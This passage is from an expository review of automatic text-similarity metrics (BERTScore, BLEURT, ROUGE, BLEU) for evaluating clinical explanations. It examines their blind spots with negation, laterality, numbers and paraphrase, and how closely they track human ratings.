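The share of "right" drops from 25% to 15%. This is a drawback for chest X-rays, because words for the side of the body are common in the references and errors in them can be serious. The weights also depend on the test set, so the same pair of sentences can get a different score in another test set.

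Zhang and colleagues found that these weights sometimes helped a little in translation and sometimes not at all. The weights helped more with image captions, where people seem to care most about the words that name things.

### Why raw scores are so high

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but in practice BERTScores fall in a narrow band near the top of that range. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the geometry of the embeddings causes this. If a model's vectors all point in broadly the same direction, even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Greedy matching raises the scores further because it counts only each token's best match.

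Their remedy is baseline rescaling. They paired up random sentences from a large collection of web pages, a million pairs for each language and model, and averaged the BERTScores. This average is the baseline b, roughly the score of two sentences that have nothing to do with each other. The rescaled score is:

(score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

After rescaling, an unrelated pair of texts scores about 0 and an identical pair still scores 1. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the order of the systems or the correlation with people's ratings.

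Two translation systems in the same paper show how much the baseline matters. The English-to-German system has a raw F1 of 0.867, and the German-to-English system has 0.943. After rescaling, they have 0.656 and 0.664. The raw gap was almost entirely due to the scoring models, because German and English output need different ones. These figures imply a baseline of about 0.61 for the model that scored the German text and 0.83 for RoBERTa-large, a larger and more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, which scored the English text.

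*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter et al., 2022) describes how raw scores can mislead researchers. One team distrusted BERTScore because it gave a nonsensical output 0.74, which seemed far too high. Leiter and colleagues reply that 0.74 cannot be interpreted by itself because the metric has a narrow range. With RoBERTa-large, a score of 0.74 would be well below the average for two random sentences.

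Raw scores also appear in research on explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares generated explanations with human ones on e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues' collection of sentence pairs, and reports a BERTScore of 0.909 for most of the methods built on the BART model. If this is a raw score from RoBERTa-large, it would be about 0.46 after rescaling. That is a respectable similarity, but 0.909 does not mean "91% correct".

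Rescaling works less well for clinical texts because the standard baseline comes from random web sentences, which share very little. Explanations of two different patients' X-rays share much of their vocabulary and phrasing, so they would probably score well above 0 even if neither explanation was true of the other patient. Researchers could get a more useful baseline by scoring each candidate against a different patient's reference.

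### Choosing a model and a layer

BERTScore can be computed with many language models, and the scores depend on both the model and the layer used. A model like BERT passes the text through a series of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. Zhang and colleagues tested how well scores from different layers of a dozen models matched people's ratings of translations. The middle and later-middle layers usually worked best, and the final ones did noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues recommend layer 9 of 12 for the standard BERT, layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, and layer 7 of 24 for one version of XLNet.

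Scores from different models or layers aren't comparable, because each model or layer has its own geometry and therefore its own range of scores. Rescaling puts the bottom of each range at about 0, but two words can still be more similar in one model than in another. A paper that reports a BERTScore should therefore name the model, layer and software version, and say whether the authors used idf weights and rescaling. The original software has a short code for some of these settings, such as "roberta-large_L17_version=0.2.0".

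In *RadEval*, a toolkit for evaluating radiology reports, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that earlier radiology studies had computed BERTScore with different models, layers and rescaling settings. As a result, two papers may report BERTScores for the same dataset that are not comparable.

### What the first tests found in translation

The original evidence for BERTScore comes from machine translation and image captions. Zhang and colleagues used, among other data, the 2018 edition of the main annual translation competition, which had ratings for 149 systems. They measured how well the metric agreed with the raters on single sentences using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if both put every pair of translations in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

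| Translation into English from | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Czech | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.264 |

For German, these figures mean that BERTScore matched human judgments of which of two translations was better roughly 78% of the time, and BLEU 71%. For Chinese, the rates were about 63% and 59%, where chance would give 50%. BERTScore was clearly better than BLEU, but far from reliable on individual sentences.

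BERTScore's advantage over BLEU was smaller when the researchers compared whole systems, because BLEU's correlations with people's ratings were already around 0.97 for most languages. For Turkish to English, BERTScore's F1 did worse than BLEU, correlating at 0.50 with people's ratings against BLEU's 0.66, although with only five systems either figure could be due to chance.

The results varied more for image captions. Across 12 captioning systems, BERTScore's recall correlated at 0.89 with the share of captions that people found as good as human ones or better. F1 correlated at 0.32 and precision at −0.11. Zhang and colleagues think that the judges wanted a caption to mention the main objects in the picture, which raises recall. So the best version of the score depends on the task, and the results for translation don't show which version suits explanations. An explanation can be bad because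 it leaves out the key sign or because it adds a sign the patient doesn't have, which is a reason to report precision and recall as well as F1.

The researchers also ranked 560 translations from German from most to least similar to their references, once by people's ratings and once by BERTScore, and picked out examples where the two rankings differed widely. One reference mentioned a lack of knowledge of the German language, and the translation said English instead. This translation ranked 558th by people's ratings but 131st by BERTScore. The rankings differed in the opposite direction for a translation that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in. It ranked 124th by people's ratings and 551st by BERTScore. The paper says that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors" and that BLEU has the same limitation.

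This happens because "German" and "English" are both names of languages and fit the same sentences, so their vectors are similar. Even if one word matched poorly, BERTScore would average that match with good matches for all the others. Later researchers have tested this weakness more systematically, with negations, changed numbers and clinical errors.

### BLEURT: a score trained on ratings

BLEURT, which Sellam, Das and Parikh published in 2020, also starts from BERT but trains it further. The model is given a reference and a candidate and learns to predict the rating that people gave. Leiter and colleagues class BLEURT as a fine-tuned metric. BERTScore, by contrast, uses a language model without further training and applies a fixed formula to its vectors.

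Training a metric on ratings could in principle fix BERTScore's trouble with factual errors. If raters consistently mark down a translation that names the wrong language, a trained model can learn that this one word matters more than the rest, which BERTScore can't do because its formula isn't learned from ratings.

Zhang and colleagues warn that trained metrics need costly human ratings and may work poorly in a new domain. BERTScore correlated better with people's ratings of single sentences than RUSE did, even though RUSE was trained on ratings from earlier translation competitions. BLEURT came later and isn't in that comparison. Its extra training may not help much with clinical explanations unless researchers train it again on clinicians' ratings, because ratings of translated sentences contain little information about what makes an explanation of pneumonia valid.

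BERTScore and BLEURT still depend on shared words. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, used regression to separate the influence of meaning, grammar, word forms and word overlap on several scores. All the metrics they studied, including BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT, responded to meaning to some degree but were also substantially sensitive to word overlap. In the pneumonia example, that sensitivity would favour the incorrect candidates, B and C, which copy most of the reference, over the paraphrase, A.

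### One vector for a whole sentence

Another approach is to turn each text into a single vector and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Papers often call this "semantic similarity" or "embedding similarity", and readers can confuse it with BERTScore because it may use the same language models. BERTScore compares individual tokens and then averages the similarities, while this approach combines each text's tokens first and makes only one comparison.

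Sentence embeddings are convenient for searching large collections because a program can store one vector per text. They are less useful for finding out what went wrong, because a single cosine similarity doesn't show which words matched well and which didn't. BERTScore's table does, so a researcher can see that "lobe" matched poorly. Zhang and colleagues also point out that working with tokens lets users give important words more weight.

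The best-known example in radiology uses CheXbert, a version of BERT trained to label reports with 14 observations, such as pneumonia or pleural effusion. The usual CheXbert similarity represents each report as one vector and computes the cosine between the two vectors. Other researchers have used CheXbert's embeddings in BERTScore, and Rio-Torto and colleagues use a CheXbert variant in the WeNLEX study. These are different scores, so the name "CheXbert" alone doesn't identify the method.

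CheXbert's training should make its vectors sensitive to whether a report affirms or denies a disease. There is less reason to expect them to be sensitive to location, since the training labels record which conditions are present and not which lung they are in. Candidate B, which has the pneumonia on the wrong side, would get the same pneumonia label as the reference.

Some evidence suggests that the CheXbert similarity adds little to BERTScore. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a 2026 assessment of a chest X-ray report generator, compared both with a score for the clinical terms and relations that two reports share. The CheXbert similarity contributed little to predicting that score after the analysis accounted for BERTScore.

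### Does a clinical language model help?

A general language model is trained on relatively little clinical prose, so its vectors may not reflect that two medical terms are related. Zhang and colleagues advise using a model trained on the relevant domain when one exists. A common choice in medicine is Bio_ClinicalBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific text and clinical notes. Switching models changes only the vectors, not how BERTScore compares them.

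*Beyond images* (Aksoy, Sharoff and colleagues, 2024) scored the same generated X-ray reports with general BERTScore and with Bio_ClinicalBERT. The best system had 0.218 on the general score and 0.794 on the clinical one. Most likely, the authors had rescaled only the general score, so the gap doesn't mean that the reports were clinically good but badly worded. The clinical scores were also closer together, with five systems ranging from 0.784 to 0.794, compared with 0.181 to 0.218 on the general score. A radiologist rated reports from the best system, but the study didn't test which score followed those ratings more closely.

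Xu and colleagues did make such a comparison. They trained a language model on radiology reports and used it to compute a version of BERTScore. When the task was to search for reports with the same finding, about 60% of the new model's top five results were relevant, compared with 47% for BERT.

They then compared the scores with radiologists' counts of significant errors in 624 generated reports. The results below are Kendall correlations. A more negative number is better because reports with high scores should have few errors.

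| | General BERTScore | Radiology BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| All 624 reports together | −0.027 | −0.076 |
| Reports on the same X-ray, impressions only | −0.225 | −0.206 |

The impression, a short summary at the end of a radiology report, is the part most like an explanation. Across all the reports, the radiology version was weakly related to the error counts, and the general version had no relation that the researchers could distinguish from chance. When they compared only reports on the same X-ray, the general version did slightly better on impressions. It was also among the three best metrics for impressions and the longer findings sections combined, while the radiology version was not. The radiology model was therefore not consistently better at detecting errors, although it was much better at finding similar reports.

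Another option is to give medical words more weight. Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical BERTScore*, did this for speech recognition, where a system that hears "Prilosec" (a stomach medicine) instead of "Propofol" (an anaesthetic) makes a worse mistake than one that hears "selects" instead of "elects". Their score is:

k × BERTScore of the medical words + (1 − k) × BERTScore of all words

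The medical words are numbers and the terms on a list of about 20,000. The researchers asked 18 clinicians which of two faulty transcripts of a sentence was less useful, using 149 sentences about colonoscopies. They used part of the answers to choose k = 0.4. On the rest, the weighted score matched the clinicians' majority choice 75.9% of the time, compared with 67.2% for ordinary BERTScore.

This is the clearest evidence that clinical knowledge can improve BERTScore, but it comes from short transcripts with one or two wrong words, not from explanations. The method also depends on which medical terms are on its list. Shor and colleagues describe a sentence in which "feeding vessels" became "seeding vessels". "Vessels" was on the list but "feeding" wasn't, so the score didn't reflect how serious the error was. Words like "left" and "not" pose a similar risk because they aren't medical terms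 but can reverse a medical statement.

Clinical training doesn't always help, either. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) tested three other model-based scores on summaries of hospital stays, comparing each with clinicians' error ratings. The average correlation was 0.50 for the general versions, 0.48 for versions adapted to clinical text, and 0.47 for those with the most clinical training.

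The paper links this to copying. The summarising system took most of its wording directly from the patients' notes, and the general scores did well partly because copied text raised them. Among the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the clinical versions of one score had correlations of 0.42 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the general version. BERTScore wasn't part of this comparison, but the result suggests that a clinical model is most likely to help with explanations like candidate A, which express the radiologist's reasoning in different words.

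## When do the scores and the meaning disagree?

In the pneumonia example, word overlap ranks the candidates almost in reverse of the order a doctor would choose. Candidate B, which puts the disease in the wrong lung, and candidate C, which negates the diagnosis, score far above candidate A, the accurate paraphrase.

Here, a sound explanation scored low and wrong explanations scored high. The table gives more examples of both, scored against the same reference, "Right lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumonia".

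| Candidate | Difference from the reference | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound explanations** | | | |
| Airspace opacity at the right lung base suggests pneumonia (A) | synonyms | 0.235 | 0 |
| RLL consolidation c/w pneumonia | abbreviations | 0.333 | 0 |
| Consistent with pneumonia: right lower lobe consolidation | word order | 0.933 | 0.515 |
| Right lower lobe consolidation | shorter | 0.667 | 0.368 |
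| The film shows consolidation in the right lower lobe and this appearance is consistent with pneumonia | longer | 0.667 | 0.229 |
| New opacity since last week in a patient with fever and cough | another valid reason | 0.100 | 0 |
| **Wrong or empty explanations** | | | |
| Left lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumonia (B) | wrong side | 0.875 | 0.841 |
| Right lower lobe consolidation is not consistent with pneumonia (C) | negation | 0.941 | 0.597 |
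| Right lower lobe consolidation is diagnostic of pneumonia | too certain | 0.750 | 0.541 |
| The findings are consistent with pneumonia | stock phrase | 0.429 | 0 |

If sound explanations score low, researchers may reject a good system or train it to copy the radiologists' phrasing. A dangerous system can look ready for use if its wrong explanations score high.

### Sound explanations that score low

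In medicine, the same thing can have many names. *StethoLM* (2026), a paper on a language model that interprets recordings of heart and lung sounds, gives the example of "basilar crepitations" and "crackles at the lung bases". Both phrases describe the same crackling noise in the same place, but they share no words, so every word-overlap score is 0.

Abbreviations cause the same problem. Radiologists may write "RLL" for "right lower lobe" and "c/w" for "consistent with", and a program that counts words can't match either abbreviation to its full form. Researchers can expand abbreviations before scoring, but some are ambiguous. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

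Changing word order affects some scores and not others. In the table, the reordered sentence keeps seven of the reference's eight words, so its ROUGE-1 is high. Its BLEU of 0.515 is lower than candidate C's because the new order breaks up the longer runs of words. ROUGE-1 avoids this problem by ignoring order, but order sometimes changes the meaning. "The effusion caused the collapse" and "the collapse caused the effusion" have a ROUGE-1 of 1, although they reverse cause and effect. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) tested this by swapping neighbouring words in generated summaries. ROUGE-1 scores were the same with and without the swaps, while ROUGE-2 distinguished the two versions best.

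Length also affects the scores. "Right lower lobe consolidation" is a complete explanation if the label "pneumonia" is displayed next to it, but it loses a third of its ROUGE-1 and almost two thirds of its BLEU. The longer sentence in the table contains every word of the reference but has a lower ROUGE-1 than candidates B and C. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested metrics on summaries with progressively longer prose, which should have left the scores roughly stable, but the scores of BERTScore and all the overlap metrics had a correlation of −1.0 with the amount of lengthening.

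Yet the same scores can miss a real loss of content. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cut words off the end of news summaries. BERTScore's recall fell as expected, but its precision rose, because the beginnings of different summaries of the same article tend to resemble each other more than the endings do. These changes cancelled out, so F1 didn't fall. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also failed the test. All the metrics passed it on single translated sentences, where the two human versions differed by only a few words. Free-text explanations of the same case often differ much more, so the scores may behave on them as they did on the summaries.

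### When two explanations give different reasons

Synonyms, abbreviations, word order and length change only how a reason is expressed. Two correct explanations can also give different reasons. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, gives the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" and the answer "Yes". One person might explain the answer with "Because she has a big smile on her face", and another with "Because her team just scored a goal".

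The two sentences share only "because", "a" and "her", which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.375 and a BLEU of 0. If a system wrote "Because she has a big frown on her face", that sentence would have a ROUGE-1 of 0.889 against the first explanation.

Better paraphrase matching can't solve this problem. A smile and a goal mean different things, so even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning should give the pair a low score. Both explanations are good because of how they relate to the picture and the answer, and a comparison of two texts doesn't include the picture.

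The last sound explanation in the table is medically equivalent to the reference. It cites a new opacity in a patient with fever and cough, while the reference gives only consolidation in the right lower lobe. Both are sensible reasons to suspect pneumonia. More references would help if one of the radiologists had mentioned the change since last week, but nobody can write down every valid reason in advance.

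Disagreement between scores and meaning is a more serious problem for explanations than for translations, because two good explanations of a label can give different reasons for it, while two good translations of a sentence should mean the same thing. A low score can therefore mean that the candidate explanation is wrong, that it is worded differently from the reference, or that it gives a reason missing from the reference.

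### Wrong explanations that score high

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the details in a radiology report that matter to clinicians, based on consultations with clinicians and published guidelines. For each kind of detail, it gives an example of a serious change and a harmless one. Several of the serious changes alter only a word or two.

**Negation.** One of their references reports no evidence of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the altered version says that a pneumothorax is present. A doctor who believed the wrong version might treat a healthy patient or leave a sick one untreated. Word-overlap scores treat "not" and "no" like any other word, checking only whether they match.

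**Side and location.** In another pair, left-sided rib fractures become right-sided ones. Spine reports have a similar problem with vertebral levels. A report that puts a damaged disc at L2–L3 instead of L4–L5 describes a different disc, although the rest of the sentence may be identical.

**Numbers and units.** ROUGE-1 does not measure how much two numbers or units differ. In Li and colleagues' example, an "irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" (part of the left lung) becomes an 8-cm mass. If the program treats "3-cm" as one word, six of the seven words match and ROUGE-1 is 0.857. The score would be the same for "3-mm", which is ten times too small, and for "30-mm", which is correct.

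**Degree of certainty.** "Consistent with pneumonia" leaves room for other diagnoses, while "diagnostic of pneumonia" doesn't. Clinicians use such wording to decide whether to order another test. ReEvalMed's example of a serious change turns a finding the radiologist called indeterminate into a flat statement that pneumonia is present. Its example of a harmless change turns a "possible" infiltrate (an older word for this kind of opacity) into one that is "likely present". Some doctors might object to that change too, so the line between serious and harmless depends on judgement.

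The stock phrase "The findings are consistent with pneumonia" fits every patient with that label and gives no reason for it, yet its ROUGE-1 is almost twice that of candidate A. *e-ViL* describes systems that learn similarly generic explanations. For example, a system explains the label "surfing" by saying that a person is riding a surfboard on a wave, when the image shows a surfing dog.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) asked several models to describe MRI scans of the lower back. MAIRA-2, a radiology model not optimised for MRI, began one report with six sentences of standard chest findings, including clear lungs and a heart of normal size. Yet its average BERTScore across the hospital reports in the test was about 0.90, compared with 0.916 for the best model. These appear to be raw scores, so the gap is more meaningful than it looks. But the best model wasn't reliable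 either. When the researchers asked the models which discs had which problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy discs) was 50% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

### One word can decide the meaning

Most of these wrong explanations score high because the scores give roughly equal weight to every word, or to every run of words of the same length, even though a single word may determine what the doctor does next. Even a critical mistake lowers the score less in a longer explanation. One wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.125 in an eight-word explanation, but by only 0.025 in a 40-word explanation.

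Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, made two versions of each of 100 restaurant reviews, one with a harmless one-word change and one with a one-word change that reversed the sentiment. In "But the staff was so horrible to us", they changed "horrible to us" to "horrible to him" in one version and "nice to us" in the other. The average scores for the two versions differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on any of the three metrics. The reversed reviews averaged 85 on BERTScore.

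They also scored machine translations of real tweets. One translation turned happiness into anger and had a BERTScore of 0.89. Another kept the meaning of its reference, changing "Sweetie like clouds" to "My love is like clouds", and had only 0.52. On average, BERTScore did fall as translations lost more of the English tweets' sentiment, but these two selected examples show how poorly a single sentence's score can reflect whether its meaning was preserved.

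Unequal weights can help only if the right words get more weight. Later versions of METEOR give less weight to function words (grammatical words that carry little content on their own), including "not". Saadany and Orăsan describe a tweet ending "may God not forgive you". Twitter's translation dropped the "not", reversing the meaning, yet METEOR gave it 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the correct translation.

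### Why opposites have similar vectors

BERTScore's vectors rest on an idea from linguistics called the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. But opposites also appear in similar contexts, as when doctors write about "mild" and "severe" enlargement of the heart. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason language models assign similar vectors to a sentence and its negation. They illustrate it with MPNet, a relative of BERT that produces one vector for a whole sentence. The table shows the cosine similarities between "Global warming is real" and other sentences, both for MPNet and for a version they retrained on negated and hedged sentences.

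| Claim in the other sentence | MPNet | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| It is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| It is undoubtedly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

In the original model, the contradiction was closer to the statement than the agreeing sentence was. The model also distinguished poorly between degrees of certainty, since the sentence about weak evidence was almost as close to the statement as the one that expressed no doubt.

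Similar vectors for opposites are only part of the problem, because BERTScore also averages over all the words. Suppose seven of candidate B's eight words match the reference with a similarity of 0.98. If "left" and "right" have a similarity of 0.90, BERTScore is 0.97. Now suppose that a much better model recognised the two words as opposites and gave "left" a similarity of 0 to every word in the reference, and "right" a similarity of 0 to every word in the candidate. The score would be:

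(7 × 0.98 + 0) ÷ 8 = 0.858

That is still slightly above candidate A's 0.853 in the earlier illustration. These similarities are invented, but the arithmetic shows that better word vectors can't fix the ranking by themselves. As long as the formula averages over words, a near-copy with one fatal error has an advantage over a paraphrase.

### Tests with negated sentences

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews studies by several research groups that tested whether model-based scores respond to negation. In one study, BERTScore and a sentence-embedding score rated 20 sentences as highly similar to their negations. In another, the scores stayed relatively high when researchers negated sentences, but fell when they damaged sentences in other ways.

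The result in He et al. looks more favourable, since most of the metrics they studied passed most of their tests, which included negation. But a metric passed if its score fell as the researchers negated more sentences, even if the drop was small or no larger than a harmless change would cause. BERTScore can pass a test like this and still rank candidate C above candidate A.

Anschütz and colleagues then tried to fix BLEURT, the score trained on people's ratings, by retraining a small version of it on tens of thousands of sentence pairs. Most pairs consisted of a sentence and either its negation or a paraphrase. To compare this version with a standard BLEURT, we can express each one's penalty for an error as a percentage of its penalty for a completely unrelated translation. The penalty for negation was about 19% in the standard version and 57% in the retrained one, but the penalty for a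 replaced number did not improve (about 6% and 5%).

Newer embedding models still have this problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine recent models scored the negation as closer to the headline, and the ninth scored the two equally. Results were more mixed on a larger collection. When people had rated the original and its paraphrase as nearly equivalent, the models scored the paraphrase as closer than the negation in 77% of cases. When people had rated them as only roughly similar, the models scored the negation as closer slightly more than half the time. Candidate A may belong in this roughly similar group, because it replaces precise terms with broader ones.

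Like Truong and colleagues' examples, these results concern single vectors for whole sentences, so they don't show exactly how BERTScore would behave. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) did use BERTScore in *MedMeta*, which gave seven language models the abstracts of medical studies and asked them to write the conclusion of a review combining those studies. In one condition, the researchers first reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts, and the models wrote false conclusions based on the reversed claims.

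A panel of three large language models graded the conclusions from 0 to 5 against the published ones. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, the average grade fell from 3.16 with true abstracts to 1.01 with reversed ones, and grades fell similarly for the other six models. But BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845 for Gemini, stayed the same for one model, and rose by up to 0.005 for the other five. These differences are within the margin of error, so average BERTScores didn't distinguish true conclusions from false ones.

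### Tests with changed numbers

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) similarly studies numbers in finance. It starts with three sentences: "Revenue increased by 3.56%", "Revenue increased by 4%" and "Revenue increased by 40%". BERTScore is higher for the last two, whose percentages differ by a factor of ten (0.976), than for the first two, which mean almost the same thing (0.964).

This happens partly because the program splits "3.56" into three tokens, "3", "." and "56", but keeps "4" and "40" as one token each. The sentences with "4%" and "40%" therefore line up word for word, and both numbers are plausible in the same position. The calculation does not treat numbers as quantities.

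To test this on a larger scale, the researchers collected 9,227 sentences from tweets, financial news and company filings, and generated versions in which only a number had changed. Some changes were random shifts. Others followed rules, such as adding a decimal place or multiplying by ten. They then asked three questions about BERTScore:

- **Does it rate the version with the closest number above the one with the most distant number?** It did so in 92% of cases for random changes and 83% for the rule-based ones.
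- **Can it rank all the versions of a sentence by the size of the change?** The Kendall correlation with the correct order was 0.54 for random changes and 0.34 for rule-based ones.
- **Given two different sentences, each with one changed version, does it give the higher score to the pair with the smaller change?** It did so in 67% of cases for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones, where guessing would give 50%.

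FinBERT, a version of BERT trained further on financial documents, did no better. Its accuracy was 49% on the hardest test and within about one percentage point of ordinary BERT's on the other accuracy tests. A clinical language model will probably not fix numerical errors either, because training on more text from the field doesn't change how the program splits or compares numbers.

The 49% figure probably understates BERTScore's performance. The researchers measured changes by subtraction, so a shift from 1,000 to 1,100 counted as larger than one from 1 to 10, an order many people would disagree with. The first test is closer to comparing two systems' explanations of the same X-ray, and there BERTScore was usually right. But the sentences in that test were identical except for the number, while explanations from two real systems also differ in wording. A wrong number lowers the score only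 slightly, so small differences in wording can easily outweigh it.

Huang and colleagues say that the problem extends to medical records. This is a reasonable inference, since the mechanism is not specific to finance, but their data contain no clinical texts.

### Serious and harmless changes in radiology reports

In medicine, ReEvalMed is the most direct test of both kinds of disagreement. Li and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one kind of detail at a time. Clinicians checked the results. The final set has 200 pairs of texts with a clinically serious difference and 200 with a harmless one.

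The researchers then averaged each metric's scores within each group. They call the average for serious errors the discriminative score, which should be low, and the average for harmless changes the robustness score, which should be high. The last column, which isn't in their paper, divides the points lost for a serious error by the points lost for a harmless change.

| Metric (0–100) | Serious errors | Harmless changes | Relative penalty for serious errors |
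|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 0.37 |
| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 0.38 |

The texts with serious errors scored higher on all four metrics. BERTScore averaged 99.5 when the altered report gave a wrong location and 99.1 when it gave a wrong size or distance.

In the last column, the four metrics are almost the same. A serious error lowered the score by a little over a third as much as a harmless change, whether the metric counted words or compared vectors. Li and colleagues conclude from the raw scores that BERTScore penalises harmless changes much less than the other metrics do (93.0, compared with 41.9 for BLEU), but doesn't penalise serious errors enough. However, BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale, so both of its penalties are small. The last column removes this effect, because rescaling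 the scores would change both penalties by the same factor.

The design of the test explains some of this. The researchers kept most of the surrounding report for the serious errors, so that the error was the main difference, but often kept only the altered part for the harmless changes. A change affects a larger share of the words in a short text, so the harmless changes were bound to score worse. The figures therefore don't prove that metrics generally score serious errors higher than harmless changes.

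A smaller part of the study supports this. Li and colleagues ranked rewritten versions of four reports by the severity of their errors. Every metric scored reports with a single serious error higher than reports with minor, harmless inaccuracies. Reports that contradicted themselves, the most severe category, also scored higher than reports with several serious errors. The researchers attribute both reversals to the small edits needed to introduce a single error or a contradiction. Four reports is a small sample, but the results fit the idea that these scores mostly measure how much of a text has changed.

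Palau and colleagues' study of spine MRI is a useful check because they describe making both kinds of change to reference reports without trimming the harmless ones. Paraphrasing and reversing a negation each lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, and moving a finding to the wrong level of the spine lowered it by 5.3%. Superficial structural changes, such as adding a standard heading or repeating sentences, lowered it by 11.5%. In this test, the serious errors no longer scored clearly higher than paraphrases, but BERTScore didn't distinguish them either.

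The researchers also swapped medical terms, which lowered BERTScore by 5.5%. This result is harder to interpret because they counted a swap between "stenosis" and "narrowing" as a serious error, although stenosis is the medical word for narrowing.

### What embeddings can and cannot repair

Embeddings help most when a metric has to distinguish an accurate paraphrase from a text about something else. BERTScore can give "crackles at the lung bases" some credit for resembling "basilar crepitations", while word-overlap metrics give it none. *StethoLM* uses BERTScore as its main text score for this reason, but warns that it can still penalise valid synonyms, again citing "basilar crepitations".

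They help much less when the competitor is a near-copy of the reference with one wrong word, because "left" gets credit for resembling "right", just as "opacity" does for resembling "consolidation". Truong and colleagues showed that retraining can teach a model to distinguish a sentence from its negation. On biomedical statements with added negations and hedges, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and the correct order rose from 0.16 to 0.47. However, retraining also made the model worse at searching for relevant texts.

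Embeddings therefore raise the unfairly low scores of paraphrases more than they lower the unfairly high scores of wrong explanations. In the pneumonia example, BERTScore would probably narrow the gap between candidate A and the other two, but it would be unlikely to put A first. It would also still give little credit to a doctor who noticed that the opacity was new.

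## How closely do the scores follow people's ratings of explanations?

Researchers had planted most of the errors in the previous section, usually one at a time. Explanations from real systems vary in many ways at once, so researchers also check how closely the scores follow people's ratings of ordinary explanations. The two founding studies outside medicine, both from 2021, found overall correlations between about 0.1 and 0.4 for single explanations.

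Rio-Torto and colleagues chose BERTScore to evaluate their chest X-ray explanations partly because it correlates better with human evaluation than other scores do.

### Explanations of three diagrams

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked 85 volunteers to explain three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show how some events make others more or less likely. In the first, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The second covers clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and the third how harvests and subsidies affect a product's cost and sales. The study had no classifier, and people wrote all the explanations.

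Other people then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The table gives the Spearman correlations between each explanation's median rating and its automatic scores, across all three diagrams.

| | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |

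BLEU-4 probably did badly because few explanations shared a run of four words with the reference. The explanation "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" had a median rating of 7 for both qualities and a BLEU-4 of 0.

Clinciu and colleagues conclude that BERTScore and BLEURT follow people's ratings better than word-overlap scores do. But BLEU-2 was close behind on informativeness, and the ranking varied by diagram. ROUGE-L followed the ratings more closely than BLEURT did on the alarm diagram (0.29 versus 0.25) and more closely than BERTScore did on the sprinkler diagram (0.28 versus 0.21). With so few explanations, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

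The design probably also made the scores look better than they would in normal use. The researchers chose top-rated explanations as references, so a high score meant that a text resembled one the raters already liked. They also removed explanations that divided the raters. Ratings of 5 or more counted as good and lower ones as bad, and an explanation stayed in only if one side outnumbered the other by at least two, which with three ratings meant all three had to be on the same side. Even for the 142 explanations that remained, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.377 for informativeness and 0.319 for clarity.

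Two explanations of the third diagram show how poorly a score can separate good from bad. The good one, with median ratings of 7 and 7, explains that the harvest and subsidies determine the cost, and that the cost determines whether anyone buys the product. The bad one, with median ratings of 2 and 1.5, reads "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" Both had a BERTScore of 0.20, and the bad one had the higher ROUGE-1 (0.36 to 0.25). But the good one had the higher BLEURT score (0.51 to 0.30).

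### Explanations of answers about pictures

The correlation study in *e-ViL* is much larger and uses generated explanations. Four systems answered questions about images and explained their answers. Raters first answered each question themselves, then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0, and the researchers averaged up to three ratings for each explanation. They did this for 3,566 explanations, all of correct answers, from three datasets:

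- **VQA-X** has everyday questions about photographs, such as which sport people are playing.
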